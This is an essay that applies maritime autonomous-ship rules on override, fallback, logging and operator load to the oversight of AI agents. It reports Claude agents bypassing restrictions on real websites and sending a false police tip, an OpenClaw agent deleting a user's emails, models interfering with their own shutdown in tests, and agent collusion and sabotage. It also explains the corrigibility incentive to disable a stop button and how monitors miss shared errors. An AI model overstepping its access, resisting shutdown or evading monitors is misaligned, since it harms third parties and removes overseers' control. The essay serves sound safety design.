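A fallback helps only if the agent enters it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting forms it should have left alone or getting around limits on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier.

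Most of them followed a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the Code's terms, such an agent is in an unsafe state, and it would never trigger an alert that goes off only when the agent enters a fallback state.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an agent in an automated test submitted false information through a public website on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the authority concerned on 7 October. The submission did little harm because the authority's own system, not an Anthropic safeguard, had marked it as spam.

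The delay also affects how long records should be kept. Under the Code, ships should store their operating data for at least 30 days. A company that kept its agents' logs for only that long would have deleted them before it discovered a case like this one.

After the discovery, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also put all its internal testing into a fallback state, with internet access switched off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make it less likely. The published cases don't show how often agents behave this way, but they are a good reason to have something other than the agent enforce the halt.

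Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier might not catch an agent that fills in the wrong form on a website it is allowed to visit, because that looks like ordinary work.

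Ending the task is also a fallback that suits only some settings, such as a test environment, where it does little harm. In the migration, a monitor that ended the task after the second server would cause the split between databases that the plan was meant to avoid. The monitor should instead block the suspicious action and hand the migration to a separate, simple program that completes or reverses the switch. The agent can then lose all its access, because the program doesn't need its cooperation.

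## Taking back control

A supervisor who returns to a ship or an agent may have to interrupt it within seconds, or may have hours to take over. The MASS Code has rules for both cases. An override should work immediately, but a new master should have time to understand the situation before becoming responsible for the ship.

### Override and transfer on ships

The IMO defines override as taking control of a function that is "under autonomous or remote operation". An override can therefore displace a person as well as a computer, for example when an officer on board takes the helm from an operator ashore. For navigation, the Code sets four conditions:

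1. The override works from every place where somebody can control the ship's navigation.
2. It is simple to operate.
3. It is independent of the system that it overrides.
4. It gives control immediately.

The means of regaining the steering must work independently of the navigation system, in case that system is faulty. A button on the system's screen stops working when the computer freezes, but a switch that disconnects the computer from the steering gear still works. The switch also has to be simple, because the person using it may have been asleep two minutes earlier.

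A transfer of control is more gradual. The ship and the control stations should be able to synchronise all the necessary information. It should be impossible to control the ship from two places at once, and displays on the ship and ashore should clearly show which place has control. The ship should never be without control during the transfer, even if an emergency at the remote operations centre prompted it. A new master should become "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre before taking over as the one responsible master.

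Two controllers can do more harm than one. If an operator ashore turns the ship to starboard to avoid a ferry while an officer on board turns it to port for the same reason, the turns may cancel out and leave the ship on its old course, even though either one alone might have worked.

A similar conflict can arise with agents. If a supervisor corrects a wrong price on a website by hand while the agent is still running, the agent may see that the price doesn't match its plan and change it back. A program outside the agent can prevent this by numbering each period of control. If the agent works in period 7, the supervisor's takeover begins period 8, and the website then rejects any change labelled 7. This also blocks a command the agent sent just before the takeover that arrives late.

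Someone who takes control immediately can't have understood much beforehand, so the rules for override and transfer seem to conflict. For an agent, a company can largely avoid this conflict by separating stopping from taking over. Stopping requires little knowledge, as long as it triggers the fallback people have chosen for that stage of the work, but restarting requires much more. The company could let any colleague on call stop the agent, but only a supervisor who has caught up on its work restart it.

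### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email while she told it from her phone to stop. Yue is a researcher and the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini and could message from a chat app. Willison (2026) quotes her posts about the incident and describes the screenshot of her messages.

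Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier text, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then began deleting old emails in bulk. She wrote to it four times in about three minutes, then ran to the Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she killed the agent's processes there.

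The agent had worked well on the test inbox for weeks, but that inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so the test couldn't have revealed this fault. Schemes that give an agent more authority after a good record have the same weakness, because the record covers only conditions the agent has already faced.

Yue's explanation for the deletions is plausible. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, an agent with almost the same instruction began deleting emails only after compaction. But it occasionally deleted them even when the summary had kept the instruction, so a lost instruction isn't the only possible cause.

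Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she objected. The likely reason is in the software, which the developers changed within days. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, until then, a message stopped a run only if it was the command "/stop" or consisted entirely of one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. An ordinary program checked for these, without involving the AI model. None of Yue's messages qualified:

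| Time | Yue's message | Would have stopped a run before the change | Would stop one after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Her last message failed to stop the agent because it contained a second word. Even "stop!" would probably have failed, because the program didn't yet ignore punctuation. The program passed anything other than an exact stop command to the agent as ordinary text, and by default at the time it seems to have held such text until the current run ended. The agent may therefore not have read her orders before she killed it, in which case it didn't disobey them.

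The code change doesn't mention Yue, but it added two of her messages, word for word, as stop commands. It still treated "do not do that" as an ordinary message. The release notes for the update, OpenClaw (2026), list that phrase as an addition too, along with stop words in nine other languages.

According to OpenClaw's current manual, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a stop phrase still has to be the whole message. The list of stop phrases does not include "stop deleting my emails". It also no longer includes "wait", so someone who learned that word last winter may wrongly expect it to work.

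An agent that can delete things should pause at any message containing the word "stop" and ask what the user meant. Strict matching would prevent false stops, such as when a user writes "stop including newsletters in the summary" without wanting to end the run, but a brief pause does little harm. Suppose only one in 20 messages containing "stop" is an emergency, each needless pause wastes a minute, and a missed emergency takes an hour to repair. Pausing for all 20 wastes 19 minutes and saves 60.

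### The case against the Code's conditions

The Code applies to ships, but its four conditions help to show what went wrong:

| Condition | What OpenClaw provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Available wherever someone exercises control | The phone could send both orders and stop commands | Yue couldn't stop the agent from the phone and had to go to the computer |
| Simple | One command or one word, sent alone | She wrote ordinary sentences, which didn't count |
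| Independent | A program recognised stop commands without the model | Her messages went to the agent that was deleting the emails |
| Immediate | "/stop" ended the run and any sub-agents | The agent was still deleting when she sent her fourth message, three minutes after the first |

In theory, OpenClaw nearly met all four. According to Tom's Hardware, readers later told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. But people in a hurry write whatever comes to mind, so a stop command that depends on remembering the exact word isn't simple. Supervisors can discover this problem by rehearsing an emergency stop before they give an agent access to anything valuable.

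OpenClaw's stop controls are also only partly independent of the agent. The manual tells users to end a background process that the agent has started by asking the agent to run a command that kills it, so this stop depends on the agent it is meant to control. Yue instead killed the processes at the computer, which did not depend on the agent but could not be done from her phone. Withdrawing the agent's access through the email account's security settings would probably come closer to meeting all four conditions. It works from a phone, even if the Mac mini has frozen, though it takes more than one tap.

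Ordinary messages now reach a working agent sooner. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the agent by default receives them before the model chooses its next step, but only after any running tools finish. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot had the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If such a loop runs as a single tool call, a message sent during it will arrive too late to save the emails.

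Users can instead choose an "interrupt" setting, in which any new message aborts the current run. With that setting, each of Yue's messages should have stopped the run. Stopping a whole session also cancels waiting messages before ending the active run, so the queue can't start new work in the meantime.

### What a returning supervisor needs

Understanding the situation usually takes longer than stopping the machine. Porathe illustrates this with Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automation suddenly handed control to pilots who struggled to make sense of their displays. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. This is one reason Porathe wants a ship's automation to always have its own plan.

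Porathe's "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display would open by itself when a ship asks for help. It has three aims:

- It gives the operator an update on the situation, with everything needed for decisions over the next one to ten minutes and nothing else. Split-second decisions stay with the automation.
- It shows how the automation understands the situation and what it intends to do.
- It offers simple tools for choosing something else.

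A sketch of a screen for overseeing a small passenger ferry in Trondheim shows how this might look. One column lists the automation's next steps and the time for each, such as 39 seconds until docking begins. Another lists emergency actions, such as stopping and drifting with the current to help someone who has fallen overboard. When a boat approaches from starboard, the screen shows the ferry's planned turn as a solid green line, with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that comply with the collision rules, and yellow and red lines show those that don't. The operator can click on a different line or, as a last resort, press "manual" and use the joystick.

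The display appears only if the automation detects a problem. If the automation misidentifies the problem, the operator loses time reading irrelevant information. Porathe acknowledges both weaknesses. Pandemic restrictions ruled out interviews with operators, so the paper is a desk study, and we don't know whether the display would speed up a takeover.

During an outage, the copy of the ship's control system that Porathe would run ashore might also pick up the positions of nearby vessels from other ships and coastal radio. For an agent, whose copy could soon diverge from the original, a written record of decisions, open commitments and pending questions would serve the purpose better. For the agent that is replacing a payment library, it might include these entries:

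| Part of the record | Example | What the supervisor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 01:15: kept the old rule for rounding refunds. The alternative was to round down. This can be changed until the release. | Reverse the decision while that is still easy |
| Open commitments | 17:55: told the sales team that the test site would be back by 10:00. It is still offline. | Keep the promise or warn the sales team |
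| Pending questions | 02:10: asked whether to keep the old library for refunds on payments older than 180 days. Without an answer by 09:00, refunds stay as they are. | Answer before the default takes effect |

Commitments are the easiest of these to forget, and stopping an agent doesn't cancel what it has promised in the company's name. If the supervisor stops the agent at eight, the test site stays offline, and the sales team may discover this in front of a customer.

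As with check-in messages, ordinary programs should fill in what they can, such as times, changed files and money spent. The supervisor should also be able to open the full list of tool calls from each entry.

A late answer also has to be matched to the right question. OpenClaw directs a plain reply to the agent's open question before treating it as a new instruction. If it can't confirm whether an answer got through, it reports this instead of resending the answer, because the agent might receive the same "yes" twice and take the second as permission for something else.

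### Logs for the investigation

Investigators need a complete record rather than the short one a returning supervisor needs. Under the Code, ships should log enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including remote control and automated decisions. The logs should survive an accident and be available to investigators on request. Remote operations centres should keep their data in tamper-proof storage.

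The IMO's 30-day minimum is probably enough for a serious accident at sea, which usually comes to light sooner, but it would have been too short for the false police tip that Anthropic discovered so late.

For an agent, a complete record should include the model version, its permissions, every tool call and result, and every summary that replaced earlier text. It should also show when each of the supervisor's messages arrived and when the model received it. In Yue's case, the summary would show whether the agent had lost her instruction, and the message times would show whether it could have read her orders to stop.

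Storing logs for longer has a drawback, because the log of an agent that reads email contains messages from people who never agreed to have them stored. A company could keep the full text for a few months, and after that keep only the times, commands and permissions.

### A named person without the means to act

The Code requires a human master in every mode of operation. One argument for this is that it gives somebody a reason to check that the override works before the ship leaves port. Another is that nobody can blame everything on the software afterwards. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a talk in which the researcher Kate Crawford discussed Yue's case. Crawford uses "accountability laundering" for companies' habit of blaming the algorithm, and wants an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions.

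But a name on a certificate doesn't give anyone control, which is why Leite Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap". For example, the law of the sea obliges states to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore may know about a drowning sailor and want to help, but can do little if the ship's rescue equipment needs a crew. The Code therefore calls for equipment that works with nobody on board.

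Requiring a named human can even make accountability worse. A company that sells an agent with a poor stop function can blame the supervisor who started the run, even though that person had little influence over what happened. The people who designed the stop function then escape blame. This seems to me as much a way to evade responsibility as blaming the algorithm.

Leite Neves da Luz identifies four dimensions of real control, and a company can turn them into questions before it puts anyone in charge of an agent:

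1. Does the supervisor get accurate information that they can understand?
2. Is there enough time to act on it?
3. Is it clear who may give which orders?
4. Will the records show afterwards what happened, and whether anyone could realistically have intervened?

Yue could see the agent's commands on her phone and had undisputed authority over her inbox. She had a few minutes to intervene, though many emails may have been gone before her first message. But the words she used did not trigger a stop. She called the incident a rookie mistake, and she was partly responsible because she had relied on an instruction to restrain an agent that had permission to delete. OpenClaw's developers share the responsibility because they had decided that only six words and one command would count as a request to stop.

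The Code also distinguishes these roles. The master is responsible for operating the ship safely, while people should be able to trace the software to those who develop, deploy or operate it.

### The European Union's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as "high-risk". Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Those people must also have an override, such as a "stop" button, that interrupts the system and triggers a fallback in which it halts in a safe state.

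Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In principle, this requirement addresses much of the capability gap. The organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough in the case of the false police tip.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Unlike the MASS Code, the Act will then be binding. But an agent that tidies an inbox or updates a payment library normally isn't high-risk, so companies will still have to decide whether to give such agents a working stop.

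### When stopping conflicts with the task

The main difference between a ship and an AI agent is that the agent works towards a goal, chooses its own steps, and may be able to work out that it can't finish if somebody stops it. A ship has no aims of its own. Its autopilot keeps to a course, but it can't work out that an officer is about to switch it off, let alone prevent it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They argue that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without fearing death. Suppose an agent maximises a score, gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if somebody stops it first, and expects a 30% chance that its supervisor will press the stop button. Its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if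 it disables it. The supervisor may have an excellent reason to press the button, but the score doesn't take that reason into account.

An obvious remedy is to award points for being stopped as well. With *s* points for a stop, the agent expects 7 + 0.3*s* if it leaves the button alone:

- If *s* is below 10, the agent still does better by disabling the button.
- If *s* is above 10, it does best by getting itself stopped, for example by alarming the supervisor on purpose.
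- If *s* is exactly 10, it gains nothing from either.

Soares and colleagues examined ways to balance the two scores automatically, so that the agent is always in the third position. The agent then has no reason to resist a stop, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. It gains nothing by reporting a broken button, and it could start a sub-agent that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to avoid manipulating its supervisors and to make sure any agents it creates are corrigible too. They found no proposal that met all their requirements.

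The off-switch game described earlier offers a partial answer, but only while the robot remains unsure what its human wants.

Today's agents don't calculate a score in this way when they choose an action, so the argument doesn't prove that they will resist. But in tests in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, while others accepted it. Yue's case is different, because her agent probably hadn't read the messages. Both problems would look the same on a supervisor's phone, though, because the agent keeps working after an order to stop.

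An agent's stop control needs to be independent even more than a ship's override does. A ship needs an independent override because its navigation computer may fail, but an agent may treat the stop control as an obstacle to its task even when it is working properly. The control should run outside the agent and halt every sub-agent, and the agent should not have permission to change it.

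## One supervisor for many ships or agents

A shore centre saves money mainly if each operator can look after several ships, and much of the appeal of AI agents is that one person can start a dozen of them. But the time allowed for a response may be enough for an operator with one ship and far too short for an operator who is busy with another.

### Six ships to an operator

MUNIN, the European project that designed an unmanned bulk carrier, expected a fairly large shore centre where each operator would watch up to six ships on the open ocean. Porathe, who took part in the project, explains that operators would have fewer ships in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring. Planners can schedule much of this in advance because they know roughly when a ship will reach a strait or a port. They could give each operator both ocean passages and port entrances, so that nobody spends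 a whole shift on difficult work or watching an empty sea. Back-office specialists would deal with incidents the operator couldn't solve quickly.

The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator and regulates staffing ship by ship. For each ship, the centre needs a separate certificate and a "minimum safe manning document", which defines the roles needed to operate that ship safely in normal operation and in emergencies. A centre with several ships also needs a joint plan for watches and other tasks, approved by every national authority that issued one of the manning documents. Without this plan, a centre could rely on the same operator for emergencies on three ships, and the separate documents would not show the conflict.

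Under the Code, if a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, "it may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. This is weaker than automatic re-approval, but it accounts for the way a second ship changes the situation of the first. Similarly, when a supervisor starts a fifth agent, each of the other four may wait longer for an answer, so their T_MR goes up even though nothing else about them has changed.

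The IMO also has rules for alerts. A screen that shows alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship, and the operator should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. If practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. When an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over. Somebody else then has to look after their other ships, which is a problem if every operator in the centre is already supervising six.

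Supervisors of agents could use the same rules. If requests from eight agents arrive in one long list, a supervisor who gets into difficulty can't easily hand over part of it. Sorting the list by project would let a colleague take two projects and leave the rest.

### What people miss when they only watch

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley argued in 2017 that as automation becomes more reliable, the people who oversee it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. They have little to do, their attention wanders, and they lose practice. This "out-of-the-loop" problem can affect someone who watches a single ship all day as well as someone who oversees six.

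Under the Code, situational awareness means perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. People can manage the first and still fail at the third. Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, using events he reconstructed from an interim investigation and press reports. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the ship's diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard. It drifted to within about a ship's length of the rocks before the engineers restarted the generators.

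The crew had seen every alarm, but Porathe presumes they didn't realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. A supervisor who dismisses 18 "retried and succeeded" notices from an agent could make the same mistake, because each notice is harmless on its own and only the series shows that something is running out.

Rødseth and Wennersberg would avoid having one operator continuously watch one ship on which nothing happens. Constrained autonomy frees the operator until the automation calls. This would also prevent boredom in supervising agents, but it relies on the agent to notice that it needs help, which agents in HiL-Bench often failed to do. A supervisor of six agents could also closely read the work of one agent each day. That would be more interesting than skimming all six, and the supervisor would still know the work well enough to judge an alarm.

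### How many machines one person can serve

In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for the number of robots one person can supervise, which they called "fan-out":

number supervised = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose a ship can sail for 50 minutes unattended and then needs 10 minutes of attention. While it sails alone, the operator has time for five others, so the total is 50/10 + 1 = 6. (The match with MUNIN's figure comes from the numbers in the example and isn't evidence for it.)

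The formula gives an upper limit, since an operator can handle six such ships only by working all 60 minutes of every hour, and only if the ships take turns perfectly. Real calls come at irregular times, so some ships have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model that keeps the averages of 50 and 10 minutes but draws both times from exponential distributions.

| Ships per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention | Longest wait if all call at once |
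|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 47% | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 14 minutes | 50 minutes |

With six ships, the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet a ship that calls waits 14 minutes on average. A manager who looks only at how busy the operator is would probably conclude that the operator could handle another ship.

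The last column assumes that each call takes exactly 10 minutes. If one outage makes all six ships call together, the operator gets to the last one after 50 minutes. That ship can rely on help only if

T_DL > 50 minutes + T_MR

With a T_MR of one minute, the sixth ship's automation has to keep it safe for more than 51 minutes. Two ships that meet head-on at 18 knots each may have only 20 minutes from first radar contact. If every ship the centre oversees had a 20-minute deadline, the operator would be ready for the first after 1 minute, the second after 11 and the third after 21. One person could then guarantee help to only two ships, although the formula allows six.

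If two specialists from the back office join the operator, three people share the six calls and no ship waits more than 10 minutes. An operator working alone can still be ready in time if the calls are taken in the right order. Suppose the six ships have deadlines of 12, 25, 35, 45, 60 and 60 minutes. An operator who takes the most urgent ship first will meet all of them. In the opposite order, the operator would reach the last two ships after 41 and 51 minutes, missing their deadlines of 25 and 12 minutes. Each alert should therefore show how much time is left, or the operator may answer calls in the order they arrive.

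Attention time is harder to estimate for agents because it grows with the amount of work. Suppose a supervisor needs 10 minutes to review each hour of an agent's unattended work. With hourly checks, the formula gives 60/10 + 1 = 7 agents. With a check every ten hours, it gives 600/100 + 1 = 7. Longer runs give the supervisor time to sleep, but one person can supervise more agents only if each hour of work takes less time to review.

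### One fault in every copy

Shipbuilders install several generators so that a ship can lose one and keep sailing. On the *Viking Sky*, all the generators probably had too little oil, so the backups failed for the same reason as the machines they were backing up.

Agents that run on the same model have much more in common than generators do. If one copy deletes last year's invoices when told to "clean up old records", every other copy that receives this instruction may do the same. Ships of different designs are less likely to share such an error, though ships that run the same navigation software could.

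Shared faults, even rare ones, can account for most of the risk that all the agents need help at once. Suppose each of six agents has a 5% chance of needing help on a given night. If their problems are independent, all six will need help on the same night about once in 64 million nights. A shared fault that stops all six on one night in 100 will do so three or four times a year.

A supervisor can reduce this risk by running one agent on a new kind of task and reading the result before starting the other five. If the instruction was ambiguous, the supervisor has one set of deleted invoices to restore instead of six. The Code's rule that an abnormal situation on more than one ship counts as an alarm would also help. When two agents make the same strange request, a program could pause every agent that shares their model or instructions until somebody has reviewed the request.

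### Two proofs by teams of agents

In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and mathematicians have had a proof since 1995. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the work took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, and that the proof is 13 million lines long. A person reading one line a second for 40 hours a week would need about 90 weeks to finish it.

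The supervision was light. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, records that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. They wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. In one typical instruction, quoted in Anthropic's announcement, the researcher asked the agents to get a theorem by Barry Mazur "done soon".

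Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by keeping a map of all the statements the proof needs and how they depend on each other. An agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, so it doesn't have to remember the state of the whole project. These lookups replaced much of what a human manager would have done, such as assigning work and preventing duplication.

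The agents made mistakes during the successful run too. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued that one case held instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent tried to write a proof using the lemma.

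The agents' time estimates were often badly wrong. They expected one step to take weeks, and one of them finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes. Another agent expected to prove a lemma in days, although the proof needed a result that the project estimated would take months. A supervisor who scheduled check-ins using these estimates would have come back at the wrong times.

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, someone on the team asked whether the work was finished. An agent replied that the platform had checked each piece only against the statements of the pieces it depended on, and that an independent check was still to come. Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built the proof as a single project. They also used an outside tool to confirm that it proved the intended statement, and a second, independently written checker accepted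 the proof.

A few weeks later, Anthropic repeated the experiment without a researcher steering the agents. Martin reports that 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, finished in 28.7 hours with a newer model. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. In preparation, the team had run 100 agents on one shared machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed this shared cause of failure.

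The company Axiom took on a longer proof with more people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The code proves the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof is roughly 15,000 pages long. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, so the project isn't really an example of one person supervising many agents. The staff gave the agents a detailed plan based on the published proof. The project found a problem in one published argument, and the finished proof avoids it by taking a different route.

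### Work that a computer can check

These projects show that a few people can supervise a very large amount of work if they don't have to read most of it. A supervisor of a Lean proof needs to be sure of the statement at the top, the definitions it uses and the checker. Lean checks the other 13 million lines. If every reviewer missed a false lemma, it would waste the agents' time, but it wouldn't make the result wrong because it would have no valid proof.

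Tests can check software in a similar way, but they cover less. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. For about $20,000 and without active human intervention, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Building Linux is a demanding test because Linux is large and a single bad translation can keep it from working. But a compiler could pass that test and still mistranslate some other program, whereas a proof that Lean accepts has no untested cases.

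Much office work has nothing like this. For the agent that is replacing a payment library, tests can show that a refund reaches the right account, but not whether the company should keep refunding payments older than 180 days. Somebody also has to read an email to an angry customer to judge whether its tone is right.

Even for the proof of Fermat's theorem, mathematicians might want more than correctness. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own work about two weeks later, Claude listed many shortcomings. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. An update of Lean and its main library required changes to a quarter of the proof files, and 19% of all the files needed individual repair. Nobody had refereed the proof as mathematics. An agent whose only target is to pass a check has little reason to make the result easy to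 read or maintain.

A checker also examines only the result, not how the agents got it. An agent could break into someone's server to save computing time and still produce a correct proof. In the run with 1,000 agents, the agents therefore had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

### An AI supervisor in between

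Where no checker exists, a company can have another AI model read the agents' work and pass only the difficult cases to a person. Suppose eight agents each make 40 requests a day and a person needs three minutes for each request, or 16 hours in total. If an AI supervisor settles 95% of the requests, the person has 16 requests left, which take 48 minutes.

How safe this is depends on whether the AI supervisor makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose that of every 100 errors, 90 are slips and 10 come from a misunderstanding that the supervisor shares because it runs on the same model. If the supervisor catches nine in ten of the slips but only two in ten of the shared errors, 9 + 8 = 17 get through. Adding a second copy of the supervisor would catch most of the remaining slips but might well miss the same 8 shared errors, leaving about 9. If every copy misses those 8, adding more copies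 can't bring the total below 8. If the second reviewer instead doesn't share the misunderstanding and catches nine in ten of both kinds, about 2 errors get through.

The log of the Fermat run shows that the agents caught many of each other's errors even though they used the same model. These included the false lemma that one had argued for and another computed. So a copy can be a useful reviewer, particularly if it uses a different method. But twice within three hours on the last evening, an agent cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation, which is roughly like concluding from 0 × 3 = 0 × 5 that 3 equals 5. The first time, the agent noticed its mistake and found a correct argument. The second time, a reviewing agent had used the faulty reasoning to pass a false lemma, and another agent had to object. Two slips don't prove much, but we would expect copies to repeat the same kind of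 error.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It also reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another like a tool, with a well-defined question and answer, but struggle as long-lived colleagues without a clear hierarchy. An AI supervisor may therefore do better with a narrow question, such as whether a command would change anything outside the payment folder, than with a general instruction to monitor the team.

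It should also be separate from any agent that manages the work. In the run with 1,000 agents, the lead assigned tasks, and the software sent it 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going. Such reminders are reasonable for a manager, but an agent under this pressure shouldn't also decide which safety rules the team may relax.

Faas and colleagues distinguish "complementary" oversight, in which the person and the system form their judgments independently, from "hybrid" oversight, in which the person's judgment rests partly on what the system reports. A person who oversees many agents by reading only an AI supervisor's summaries is doing hybrid oversight. If a summary describes a deletion as routine maintenance, that person has no separate reason to doubt it.

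To stay partly independent of the AI supervisor, the human supervisor can read a random sample of the requests it settled by itself, along with the original logs. Even if all 30 requests in a sample are fine, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%, so a small sample can reveal only an AI supervisor that makes many mistakes. A company can learn more by planting mistakes of known kinds, as HiL-Bench did with missing information, and counting how many the AI supervisor passes on to the human. The planted mistakes should include ones that the agents' own model tends to make, because the AI supervisor is most likely to miss those.

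An AI supervisor can act overnight, when the human can't. It makes sense to let it pause an agent at any time but not approve an irreversible action, because a mistaken approval could delete the only copy of a database, which is worse than the night's work a needless pause may waste. It also shouldn't be able to renew the agents' leases, because a fault it shares with them could then keep all of them running until morning.
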